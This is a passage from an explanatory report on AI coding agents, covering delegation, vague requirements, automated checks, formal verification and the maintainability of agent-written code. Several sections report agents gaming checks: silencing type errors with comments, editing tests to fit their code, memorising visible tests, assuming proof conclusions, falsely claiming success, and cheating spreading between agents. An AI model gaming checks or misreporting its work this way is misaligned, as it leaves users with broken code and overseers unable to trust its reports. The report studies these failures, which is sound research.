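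Monitoring a training run mostly means watching measurements and recognizing signs of trouble. Serving code has to be correct, run fast on particular hardware, and fit a large existing system, so a researcher may reject a correct version. OpenAI's estimates don't establish that this is the reason, but it would match Microsoft's experience with performance work.

Task length mattered less than the type of task. In October, agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The October gap between the two lengths was 11 percentage points, compared with 54 between monitoring and serving code.

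METR's formula turns these figures into rough time horizons. If typical tasks in the two groups take three and six hours, the 50% horizon was about 0.9 hours in March and 2.4 hours in October. That is rapid progress, but 2.4 hours is far below the work week that METR reports for the best models on its own tasks. The comparison is loose because METR's tasks are easier to check, and because OpenAI counts a task as a failure if a researcher had to step in at all.

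Better choices about what to delegate may also explain part of the gain, since the mix of tasks changed between March and October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticized the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work.

### What happens when details are missing

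Microsoft's engineers got better results from detailed requests, but they may also have written the most detail for the tasks they understood best. An experiment can separate the effect of detail from that of understanding by removing information from the same task. *AM-Bench* (2026) does this with the goal, the context and the constraints. In a request to add refunds to a shop, for example, the goal is that customers can get their money back. The context includes which payment company the shop uses, and one constraint is that nobody may receive more than they paid.

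When the goal was missing or vague, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57.2 percentage points. Missing or vague context led agents to use an average of 66,600 more tokens without succeeding more often. Missing or vague constraints led agents to break the rules.

Omitting a detail reduced success more than making it vague did, but it sometimes raised the completion rate or lowered the cost. An agent that isn't told about the refund limit has less to do, so it may finish sooner and report success. A quick, cheap result can therefore be a bad sign, and only someone who knows about the missing constraint will notice the problem.

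The effects look much smaller in real projects. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) found that Copilot's pull requests were 4% more likely to merge when the issue clearly suggested an underlying cause, as Toub's thread-safety request did. They were 7% more likely to merge for familiar kinds of task and 2% less likely when the issue referred to outside material. Smaller effects are to be expected, because few real issues omit the goal altogether and people can add missing details during review. These are associations, so clearer issues may simply describe easier bugs.

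An agent could make up for a vague request by asking questions, but Microsoft's usually didn't. It ran unattended and acted on its own reading of the request, which suited clean-up work but not the BCrypt task. *Asking What Matters* (2026) notes that software requests often leave out the expected behaviour, the computing environment or limits on how to build the solution. It also examines which questions users can answer.

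*SWE-Clar* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 100 requests for new software with incomplete requirements. The agent questions a simulated client, played by another model, and then builds the program. It receives one score for how well it understands the requirements and another for the share of its programs that pass every acceptance test. Separate scores help distinguish agents that need better programming skill from those that need to question the client better. Real clients are harder to question than simulated ones because they may change their minds or contradict each other.

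### Building whole programs from requirements

Most of the tasks discussed so far change an existing program, so the agent can find in the code many details that the request leaves out. An agent building something new has only the written requirements. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) discusses Vibe Code Bench, in which models build a complete web application from a short specification. Recent models got much of the tested functionality working, but the benchmark does not measure security, connections to other systems or whether the application keeps running.

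*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. An agent receives a program's documentation and a copy it can run but not read, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, which processes video, and SQLite, a widely used database. None of the nine models tested by May 2026 fully reproduced any of them. The best model passed at least 95% of the hidden tests on only 3% of the programs.

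The count of zero is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. According to *SpecFirst* (2026), a typical program in the benchmark has about 770 hidden tests. If an agent had a 99.9% chance of passing each test, independently, it would pass all 770 only 46% of the time. At 99%, it would do so less than one time in a thousand. The result at the 95% standard is more informative, because that standard allows dozens of failures per program and the models still fell short. The models have improved since May, and on METR's trend the length of checkable task they can complete has nearly quadrupled.

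Agents in both ProgramBench and the Bun rewrite could run the original program and compare its output with their own. But Bun's agents could also read the old code, and they had a test suite that other people had built up over years. In ProgramBench, an agent has to work out which inputs to try, and it never learns about behaviour that those inputs don't trigger.

Agents are weak at writing tests that catch faults. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) gave them written specifications for 165 open-source applications, asked them to write tests, and ran those tests on mutants, which are copies of an application that have each been altered to break one requirement. The strongest agent's tests caught just over half of the mutants. Access to a working copy of the application didn't help. The test suites were often too small, and they missed the combinations of inputs that would have exposed the faults. The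 agents did better at writing the applications themselves, which passed most of the benchmark's own tests.

Such a test suite catches errors about as well as the lax one in the earlier example, where about a third of the work that passed was wrong. The real share may be lower, because many mistakes break several requirements at once and are easier to catch than a mutant. It may also be higher, because an agent that misreads the specification will repeat the misreading in its tests.

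### Old code, rare languages and specialized libraries

Project age is a weaker predictor of success than people often assume. Toub compared seven of Microsoft's .NET projects over the same ten months. A new library that implements a published specification for connecting AI models to tools had a success rate of 77.3%, compared with 67.9% for dotnet/runtime. But the C# compiler project, which has decades of history, reached 74.7%, while Aspire, a set of cloud tools that dates from 2023, had the lowest rate, at 64.8%. The new library probably benefited more from having a specification than from being new.

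Specialized code wasn't always a problem. In dotnet/runtime's regular-expression library, reviewers merged 19 of the 23 decided pull requests (82.6%), though that is a small sample. Toub says success is most likely in C# libraries where the code follows clear patterns and has good tests.

The parts of dotnet/runtime written in C++ were much harder for the agent. The C# compiler catches many mistakes that C++ allows, and the agent misunderstood which part of the program was responsible for releasing memory. The runtime also has to avoid most of C++'s standard library, so habits that work in other projects are wrong there. Some of the code relies on poorly documented processor features, and one recent bug appeared only when a program used tens of gigabytes of memory. The agent ran only on Linux, so it could not compile the Windows code. GitHub had begun to remove that limit by March 2026, but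 the .NET team had not yet been able to use the change.

The merge rates for this C++ code look high, but Toub warns that they are misleading. Engineers gave the agent only a few carefully chosen tasks there and did most of the work another way, so ranking the parts of the project by merge rate would miss one of its hardest areas.

There is much less evidence about rare languages. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied only Python projects. Of ProgramBench's 200 programs, 107 are in Rust, 46 in Go, 45 in C or C++, one in Java and one in Haskell. None are in COBOL, which many old banking and government systems still use. The Bun rewrite involved Zig, a fairly uncommon language, but the agents only had to read it. There is little data on how well current models write new code in a rare language for an old system with few tests.

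## How far unstated requirements can be turned into checks

In dotnet/runtime, the agent's success rate rose after engineers enabled it to build and test its code. Advocates of automatic checks generalize from cases like this, arguing that most agent failures come from weak checks and that a team can eliminate these failures by writing its requirements in a form a machine can test. Even the conventions that METR's maintainers enforced by reading patches would then become rules that run on every change.

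### A million lines without hand-written code

OpenAI has tried this on a large scale. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that started with an empty project in late August 2025 and did not let its engineers write any code by hand. Within five months Codex had written about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools, and hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

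The team merged about 1,500 pull requests, averaging roughly 670 lines of finished code each. At 3.5 pull requests a day, each engineer was responsible for more than 2,000 new lines daily, far too many to read carefully. Human review was optional, and agents did nearly all the reviewing.

Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools and information. When Codex failed at something, the engineers asked what was missing and had Codex build it, instead of telling it to try harder. They began with one long file of instructions, which left less room for the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to design documents, plans and a list of known technical debt, all stored with the code. If the team settles a design question in a chat, the agents can't use the answer until somebody adds it to these documents. One agent regularly looks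 for documents that no longer match the code. Naur would have called any such record incomplete, but it passes the reasons for a design on to later agents.

The team also divided each area of the product into six layers, from basic data types to the screens that users see, and let code depend on other layers in one direction only. Linters, which check code without running it, reject any change that breaks this rule. Their error messages include instructions for the agent on how to correct the mistake.

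To check behaviour, an agent starts its own copy of the product, operates it in a browser, takes screenshots and searches the logs. It can then measure whether the product meets a request such as keeping start-up under 800 milliseconds.

The engineers wrote some of the rules because the agents copied whatever patterns they found in the code, including poor ones, and cleaning up the "AI slop" used to take every Friday. One rule is to use a shared helper function instead of writing a new one. The engineers set agents to look for violations of these rules in the background. The helper function rule covers the online shop's second currency function, which no ordinary test would have caught.

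Lopopolo's account has no comparison with a team that worked differently, and OpenAI sells Codex. The product was an internal beta with a few outside testers, so mistakes were easy to correct. Lopopolo also writes that the team does not yet know how the structure of an entirely agent-written program will hold up over years.

### What each kind of check catches

Suppose an online shop needs a function that issues refunds and must never refund more than the customer paid. Different checks would find different mistakes in the function.

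| Check | A mistake it catches | A mistake it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Type checkers and linters | The code passes the amount as text instead of a number | A refund larger than the payment |
| Unit tests | A €20 refund on a €50 order leaves the wrong balance | Two €30 refunds on one €50 order, if nobody wrote that case |
| Property tests and fuzzing | Two €30 refunds on one €50 order | The money goes to the wrong customer, if the property covers only totals |
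| Comparison with an older program | A rounding rule that changed by accident | A mistake that the older program also makes |
| Running the application | The refund button does nothing | A failure that happens only when thousands of people use the shop at once |
| Review by a second model | A second copy of a rule that exists elsewhere in the project | A misreading of the request that both models share |
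| Formal proof | Any series of refunds that exceeds the payment | A requirement nobody stated, such as returning vouchers only as vouchers |

Type checkers and linters take little effort to run and cover every line, even those that no test runs. But an agent can switch them off. An engineer at Flexcompute, a simulation software company, spent three months building an 80,000-line library for computing derivatives, almost entirely with agents. When a type check failed, the agent would first try to silence the error with a comment, so the engineer had to write another check that blocks such comments.

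Unit tests run one small piece of a program on chosen inputs. In a property test, the programmer instead states something that should always be true, and a tool searches for inputs that break it. With Hypothesis, the Python tool from METR's 2025 study, such a test might look like this:

```
@given(st.lists(st.integers(min_value=1, max_value=100)))
def test_refunds_never_exceed_payment(amounts):
    order = Order(paid=50)
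    for amount in amounts:
        order.try_refund(amount)
    assert order.total_refunded <= 50
```

If the function compares each refund with the original €50 but ignores earlier refunds, Hypothesis will probably find a failing list and then simplify it, perhaps to refunds of €1 and €50. However, a function that rejects every refund also passes this test. Fuzzers don't require the programmer to state any property, but without one they find mainly crashes and memory errors, so a wrong refund amount that causes no crash goes unnoticed.

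Programs can pass all these tests and still fail as soon as somebody opens them. Willison's *Agentic manual testing* gives the examples of a server that crashes when it starts and a page that lacks an important button. He tells his agents to send requests to the running program, operate it in a real browser and look at screenshots. When they find a bug this way, they add a permanent test for it. His tool Showboat records each command with its actual output, which makes it harder for an agent to report a result it did not get.

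An agent that checks its own work can still miss whatever it left out. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 office and software tasks under seven scaffolds. In one task, a model collecting application documents downloaded a revised résumé but omitted a declaration that was still valid, then sent the applicant an unnecessary reminder. When it checked the files it had selected, it found nothing wrong because the missing file wasn't among them. Under another scaffold, the same model kept both documents. Across the general tasks, the share of work that one model, GLM-5.3, completed in full varied by up to 13.5 percentage points depending on the scaffold.

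A second model can compare the work with the request and find such gaps. At OpenAI, Codex keeps revising a change until all the agent reviewers approve it. As in the Bun port, though, copies of one model probably miss some of the same problems.

### Turning a layering rule into a check

Programmers often follow rules that nobody has written down. One common rule is that code for business decisions must not depend on code for drawing screens. If it does, nobody can reuse the business code without the screens, and a change to a button may break a calculation. Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem because the program still works. If each layer has its own folder, a short script can enforce the rule. In simplified form:

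```
LAYERS = ["types", "config", "repo", "service", "runtime", "ui"]

for file in Path("app").rglob("*.py"):
    here = LAYERS.index(file.parts[1])
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(file.read_text())):
        if isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom) and node.module.startswith("app."):
            there = LAYERS.index(node.module.split(".")[1])
            if there > here:
                print(f"{file}: {LAYERS[here]} must not import {LAYERS[there]}.",
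                      "Pass the value in as an argument instead.")
```

The first line holds the convention that a file may use only its own layer and layers earlier in the list. The script checks the import statements in every file. If a file in `service` contains `from app.ui.colours import RED`, the script prints an error with a suggested fix, because `ui` comes after `service`. Continuous integration can then block the change.

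The script misses `import app.ui.colours`, which is a different kind of statement in Python, and it misses code that loads another file by name while the program is running. An agent could also obey the rule by copying the colour settings into the `service` folder, which would create a duplicate.

Flexcompute's engineer kept finding gaps like these. The core of the library had to work without NumPy, Python's standard package for numerical work, so that another package could replace NumPy later. A checker caught the first violation within hours of the rule's introduction. But it looked only for imports between the library's own packages and missed a plain `import numpy`, so the engineer extended it repeatedly. Ten weeks later, a manual search found well over a thousand NumPy calls across dozens of files in the part of the library that computes derivatives. One package was declared not to need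 NumPy but would not run without it.

Installing that package on a machine without NumPy and trying to run it would have been a simpler check, and it would have exposed the problem at once. It would have tested the rule's purpose, while the import checker tests how the code is written. Checks on the code's text are still useful because they point to the exact line at fault, but an agent can pass them without meeting the rule's purpose.

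### Formal proof and the specification problem

A formal proof covers every input, not just the ones a test tries. A person states a property in a mathematical language such as Lean, an agent writes a proof, and a program checks every step. For that property, the share of wrong attempts that pass the check, *f* in the earlier formula, falls almost to zero.

Agents have become much better at formally verifying code. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the largest benchmark of verified code has more than 12,000 problems, and the reported pass rate in Lean was only 27% when it was released in 2025. By October 2026, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) described several established benchmarks of formal reasoning as nearly saturated. It also introduced a method for generating new problems without expert help, which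 has produced 11,533 candidate specifications for 2,045 programs. The proofs apply to a Lean translation of each program, so if the translation is wrong, the original program could have a bug despite a valid proof.

Whole projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 projects with 2,705 specifications in total, and the agents had to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent, which ran GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications and finished 27 projects within 90 minutes each. Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight, partly because it was still writing proofs when the time ran out. Failures were concentrated in projects that needed long chains of supporting results. If they had been spread evenly, a project with the average 63 specifications would almost never have been completed.

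The remaining difficulty is choosing what to prove. One specification in *Vero*, for a simple bank, reads:

```
∀ id ledger,
  accountExists id ledger = false →
  getBalance id (createAccount id ledger) = some 0
```

The specification requires that if an account does not exist yet, creating it gives it a balance of zero. A version of `createAccount` that also deletes everybody else's account would satisfy it. So would a program in which `accountExists` always returns true, because the condition is then never met. More specifications can rule out these programs, but somebody has to think of each one. A proof shows that the code meets its specifications, so people still have to judge whether those specifications cover everything they want.

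Specifications often omit speed. In three projects, some agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. This was allowed because the specifications did not cover speed. In these cases the agents proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithms.

Specifications can also be wrong. Ye and colleagues reviewed theirs by hand and still found errors when they let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy. That method finds contradictions but can't show that a specification matches what people meant or that the list is complete. Even with proofs, the researchers had to guard against cheating, such as agents adding the desired conclusion as an assumption. Of the specifications that the best agent left unfinished, the grader rejected 14% for cheating.

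### How often agents game their checks

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far passing tests can mislead. They gave agents 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel, each with a written specification and a set of visible tests. The visible tests covered one feature at a time. For a database, they might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering results separately, while a hidden test combined all three in one query. The specification required these combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets. The researchers then calculated

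gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. In the most blatant case, an agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table of memorized answers to the visible tests.

Both cheating and features that don't work together can produce the gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which points to a lack of skill. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Whatever the cause, the user gets a program that doesn't work despite a perfect test report.

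*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models for deliberate cheating. In the software tasks, it measured how often an agent asked to write a fix looked for the existing one instead. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never did. Claude Fable 5.1 did so on 10% of tasks, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 53%. But across ten kinds of work, GPT-6 Sol's average cheating rate was 72%, compared with 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. Reminders not to cheat often lowered the rates but did not reliably prevent cheating.

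Copying a published fix is good practice when a user just wants a bug fixed, but it inflates the score in a benchmark. When Cursor ran Claude Opus 4.8 under a stricter setup, its score on a multilingual version of SWE-bench fell from 91.2% to 82.0%. Rates from ordinary use are harder to find. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a review of real coding sessions that looked for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring, and found severe cases in nearly 2% of the sessions.

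The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's models, reports in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that carefully designed checks suppressed test gaming during training, but concludes that no fixed set of checks stays effective as models improve. This weakens the claim that engineers can remove failures permanently, since each new model may get around checks that worked on the last one.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

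The OpenAI product and the Bun port both relied on many agents that could see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads in such groups, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade code written to suit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish the task as specified.

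Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, a shared file showed each teammate's code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the teammate's influence. The team instructions also explained that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, and this explanation alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. Seeing one accepted cheat still had a very large effect, raising the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in another experiment.

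Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. A reviewer running the same model approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. Rejected code still shows other agents a method that works. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and asks whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop the spread.

The results depend on the model and the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When groups of 256 agents moved on to a second problem, none cheated. The researchers also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every problem had a test that honest code could not pass. Agents have less reason to cheat when their tests are sound, but the audits of SWE-bench found that faulty tests are common.

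### Tests that agents write for their own code

Many teams let the agent write both the code and the tests, so the two can share a mistake. If an agent wrongly assumes that refunds include the delivery charge, it will probably write a function that refunds the charge and a test that passes only if the charge is refunded.

An example with invented numbers shows how much it can matter who writes the tests. Suppose an agent gets half its tasks right, and 60% of its errors come from misreading the request and the rest are slips. If somebody else writes tests that catch 90% of both kinds of error, 91% of the work that passes is right. If the agent's own tests catch 90% of the slips but none of the misreadings, only 61% is right.

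An agent can also write a test that checks almost nothing:

```
def test_refund():
    assert refund(order, 20) is not None
```

This test may run every line of a simple function, giving 100% coverage, but it passes whatever amount the function pays. Flexcompute's engineer found many such tests with mutation testing, which makes small changes to the code, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, and reruns the tests. If the tests still pass, they are too weak. Doing this for a whole program is slow, so the engineer's tool altered only the lines in the current change, made at most twelve alterations, and blocked the merge if the tests missed any.

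Another rule required new tests with every change to the running code. Afterwards, the share of commits that touched tests rose from about 41% to 76%, while the share that fixed bugs stayed at about 11%. The average commit nearly doubled in size, so there were fewer bug fixes per line changed. One project isn't enough to show that the rules caused this.

Mutation testing does not reveal a misreading shared by the code and its tests. If a function wrongly refunds the delivery charge and a test requires that refund, the test will detect every change that stops the refund and will look like a strong test.

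An agent may also edit existing tests to suit its new code. GitHub's *Agent-driven development in Copilot Applied Science* describes Copilot doing this. The team responded by setting aside a group of tests that only people may change. Tests outside the agent's control are better evidence than its own, which is one reason the Node.js tests are valuable to Bun.

### What has resisted automation

Every check in Flexcompute's system began with a person noticing a failure. This works well when failures show up quickly, because the team can add a check before they happen often. But a poor choice of architecture may cause no visible trouble for months, and by then much of the program may depend on it.

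The derivatives library nearly had such a problem. Rules for computing derivatives can work forwards or backwards through a calculation. The library had mostly backward rules, and the agent proposed generating the forward rules from them. The engineer asked whether generating backward rules from forward ones would scale better, and for most functions it did. Either approach could have produced correct derivatives, so testing the answers would not have shown which to choose. The agent then connected the new design but left much of the old structure in place, which the engineer noticed only by looking at how the files were organized. Once the team had chosen the new design, it could write a check for leftover backward rules.

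Programs can check some parts of interface design, such as how fast a page loads or whether a button responds. The Qwen Team also used a rubric, a written list of criteria, to score the pages its agents built. A rubric covers only the preferences that someone has managed to describe, so a page can meet all of them and still confuse customers looking for a refund. For everyday tasks, the team relied on users to judge the result.

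Checking whether anybody wants a feature is harder still, because even a complete specification and a perfect proof can't show that. Toub turned down the stricter rule for regular expressions even though the agent had built it correctly. The engineers at OpenAI still choose what to build and turn users' complaints into criteria an agent can test. Agents can build a feature cheaply enough for a team to try it on users and remove it if they ignore it, but the team still has to wait for people to use it.

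## Whether agent-written code costs more to maintain

Nobody knows how hard code is to maintain until somebody tries to change it. When maintainers reject a working patch for poor quality, as they did in METR's study, they are predicting problems that the code may never have. In 2025 and 2026, researchers looked for those problems directly. Some had agents or people build on AI-written code, and others followed real projects for months after they started using agents.

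### Ways to measure maintainability

Static metrics are the easiest measure to collect. A tool reads the code without running it and counts features that tend to make code hard to work with. Cyclomatic complexity, for example, counts the independent routes through a function. A function with no decisions scores 1, and each `if` or loop adds one. Cognitive complexity also adds a penalty for nested decisions. Other tools count duplicated lines or warn about likely mistakes.

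A program that doubles in size will collect many more warnings even if each line is as good as before, so totals can mislead. Code can also score perfectly and still hide a serious problem. Suppose the online shop keeps its exchange rates in a table:

```
# Version A: an unknown currency causes an error
return price * RATES[currency]

# Version B: an unknown currency counts as euros
return price * RATES.get(currency, 1)
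```

Both versions have a complexity of 1, and both pass every test that uses a currency in the table. But if somebody forgot to add the yen to the table, version B turns a price of 1,000 yen into €1,000. If the shop later wants to show a message to customers whose currency it doesn't accept, a programmer working with version A can show it whenever the error occurs. In version B the error never occurs, so the new feature won't work until somebody finds out why.

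Researchers also measure churn, which is how much a piece of code changes after it is written. Frequent bug fixes are a bad sign, but frequent additions may only mean that people use the code. The most direct measure is to give a person or an agent a new task in the code and see whether they succeed and how long it takes.

### Building on human code and on agent code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, June 2026) uses this direct measure in an experiment called CodeThread. The experiment started with 1,377 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and FeatBench, which tests adding features. In each project, the researchers removed the bodies of selected functions, leaving only the names and inputs, and had an agent rewrite them from a detailed description. They kept the agent's version only if it passed every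 test that the original code passed and still failed the tests for the benchmark's own task.

This produced two versions of the same program, one with the human-written functions and one with the agent's. The same model then attempted the benchmark's task on each version, with the same request and tests. The table gives the change in resolve rate, in percentage points, when the model built on its own code instead of human code. It covers the 406 tasks that passed the filter for all four models.

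| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Results on the small benchmarks are not very informative on their own. One FeatBench task is worth about six points, so Claude's gain there is one task and GPT-5's loss is two. Totals across all 406 tasks are less noisy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 216 on human code and 191 on its own, MiniMax M2.5 fell from 217 to 192, and GLM 4.7 fell from 212 to 173. GPT-5 solved 187 on both. Across the four models, the resolve rate fell from 51% to 46%.

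The average drop was 4 percentage points for bug fixes, 6 for new features and 8 for refactoring. There were only 70 refactoring tasks, so the 8-point drop is about six tasks per model. GPT-5 did slightly better at refactoring its own code than human code.

Each model tried each task once, so luck decided some results. In the full data, a model succeeded on one version and failed on the other in 454 cases, and in 64% of those it succeeded on the human-written version. If authorship made no difference, the split should have been close to even.

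Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the drop. The benchmarks' tests come from human-written projects, so they may depend on details that only the human functions have. The models may also have seen the real fixes in training, as OpenAI found for SWE-bench Verified, and a remembered fix will fit the human code better. But the experiment also leaves out a lot of what can go wrong, because the agent filled in only three or four functions on average, inside a structure that humans had designed.

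### Changed behaviour that the tests missed

Patel and colleagues then looked for what distinguished the cases in which only the human version worked from those in which only the agent version did. The complexity and length of the first-step code made no measurable difference, but changes in how the agent's functions checked their input or handled errors did. Such a change multiplied the odds that only the human version would work by 1.83 (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92), which would raise a 60% chance to 73%.

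A language model did the labelling, but the researchers checked 50 of its labels by hand and agreed with 48 on this point. A second model's labels gave a similar result.

In one TypeScript program, the agent's version of an on-screen option had a `disabled` setting that the human version lacked. The code passed all the existing tests, but clicking the option no longer opened its dialog box. In the second step, the agent gave a new option the same setting, and all nine tests for the new feature failed because its dialog never appeared. In a Go program, the human code stored the time of the latest heartbeat, a regular signal that a system is still running. The agent's code returned without storing it, so the next feature reported an empty date.

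These changes explain only part of the gap. The researchers examined 262 cases in which the agent's first step differed from the human one in more than style and only the human version then succeeded. The difference remained after the second step in 86% of these cases, but the researchers could trace the failure to it in only 21%. They could not explain most of the other failures.

### Extending a program again and again

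In CodeThread, the agent builds on agent code once, whereas *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents extend their own programs through as many as eight stages, or checkpoints. It contains 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to undo that later.

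The agent sees a description of what the program must do, but no tests. It starts each checkpoint with a fresh conversation, so only the code carries over from its earlier work. None of the 15 models completed any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints.

That score is harsh because each checkpoint includes the old tests, so one early mistake can cause every later checkpoint to fail even if the code never becomes harder to change. When Orlanski and colleagues counted only the new tests at each checkpoint, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1%.

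They also measured two kinds of decay in the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they give each function a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the total weight of functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the total weight of all functions. For example, suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20, which weighs 200, and ten 16-line functions with a complexity of 3, which weigh 12 each, or 120 together. The program's erosion is 200 out of 320, or about 63%.

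Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to a single function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. The function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, which a short helper function could have replaced. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the first to the last.

The researchers also measured 473 human-led Python projects. Average erosion was 34% in those projects and 68% in the agents' programs, and verbosity was 19% and 44%. Hobby projects scored about the same as famous ones, so the gap doesn't simply reflect the polish of well-known software. Erosion also grew by 2.6 points per checkpoint for agents, against a median of 0.5 points between the sampled commits of the human projects. The comparison of growth rates is weak, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature while a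 commit may change one line. Nobody gave the 36 problems to human programmers, so it isn't known how eroded their solutions would have been.

### Regressions that pile up

In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on real projects. They rebuilt 98 milestones from the history of seven open-source projects in five languages. Each milestone is a group of related changes that finish one piece of work, such as a new feature. Agents worked through them in order in the same copy of the project, and each milestone became available once the agent had finished the ones it depended on.

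The score combines two numbers. Recall is the share of a milestone's new tests that the agent gets to pass. Precision is the share of the agent's effects on the tests that are improvements, roughly

precision = fixed / (fixed + broken)

and the score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low. When every milestone started from the project's real code, the models scored above 80%. When they had to build on their own work, the best score was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The same model's older sibling, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 26%. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93% to 21%.

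Recall grew at a nearly steady rate throughout the sequence, so the agents could still add features near the end. Precision levelled off because they kept breaking things that had worked without repairing them. Early errors then spread to the milestones that depended on them.

The precision figures make the damage look worse than it is. An average milestone has about 17 new tests and more than 6,200 old ones. An agent that fixes 10 of the new tests and breaks 18 of the old ones has a precision of about 38%, close to the best result, even though it broke only 0.3% of the old tests. A single bug can also break many tests at once. Still, a project with continuous integration would not accept that change, and its author would have to fix it before starting the next feature. In the benchmark, the agents moved on to the next milestone with those tests still broken.

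The drop from 80% to 38% also mixes two problems, because the code that agents inherited could be badly designed or wrong. CodeThread removed first steps that failed the existing tests, so its much smaller drop is a better estimate of the effect of poor maintainability alone. Deng and colleagues show how much larger the drop is when nobody removes the errors along the way.

How the agents worked made some difference. Within each scaffold, the models that read and searched more of the code scored higher. The worst results came from agents that edited the same files repeatedly and seldom ran tests.

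### Projects that adopted Cursor

Real projects have reviewers and users, who may catch much of this. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that began using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. The researchers dated each project's adoption by its first commit of a Cursor settings file. They matched these projects with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file, and compared how each group changed. For example, if warnings rose by 50% in the adopting projects and by 15% in the others, the estimated effect of Cursor would be an increase of about 30% (1.50 / 1.15 ≈ 1.30).

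Developers added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings rose by 30.3% and total cognitive complexity by 41.6%, and both stayed high. The change in duplication was not statistically significant.

Much of this is because the projects grew. In a second statistical model, which adjusted for each project's size and growth rate, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and complexity was about 9% higher than in similar projects without it. So Cursor users mostly ended up with more code to maintain. Whether that is a loss depends on how much of the extra code is useful, which the study did not measure.

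The researchers considered whether worse code had caused the speed gain to disappear. Greater code complexity was associated with slower work later, but they estimate that complexity would have had to triple to cancel the gain, and it rose by less than 50%. They think the gain more likely disappeared because many developers grew frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

He et al. could not see how much anybody used Cursor or which model they chose. The effects on quality were stronger in projects where the people who had edited Cursor's settings file wrote most of the code, which supports the idea that Cursor caused the effects. They warn that complexity metrics come from research on human-written code and may be an unfair measure of AI code. The typical project was small, with three contributors, and the models are now old. Cursor made its agent the default only in February 2025.

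### How much upkeep agent-written files receive

If agents' files were much worse than people's, developers should have to fix them more often. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) compared 508 agent-created files with 508 human-created files from the same 100 projects and the same period, and followed each file for at least six months.

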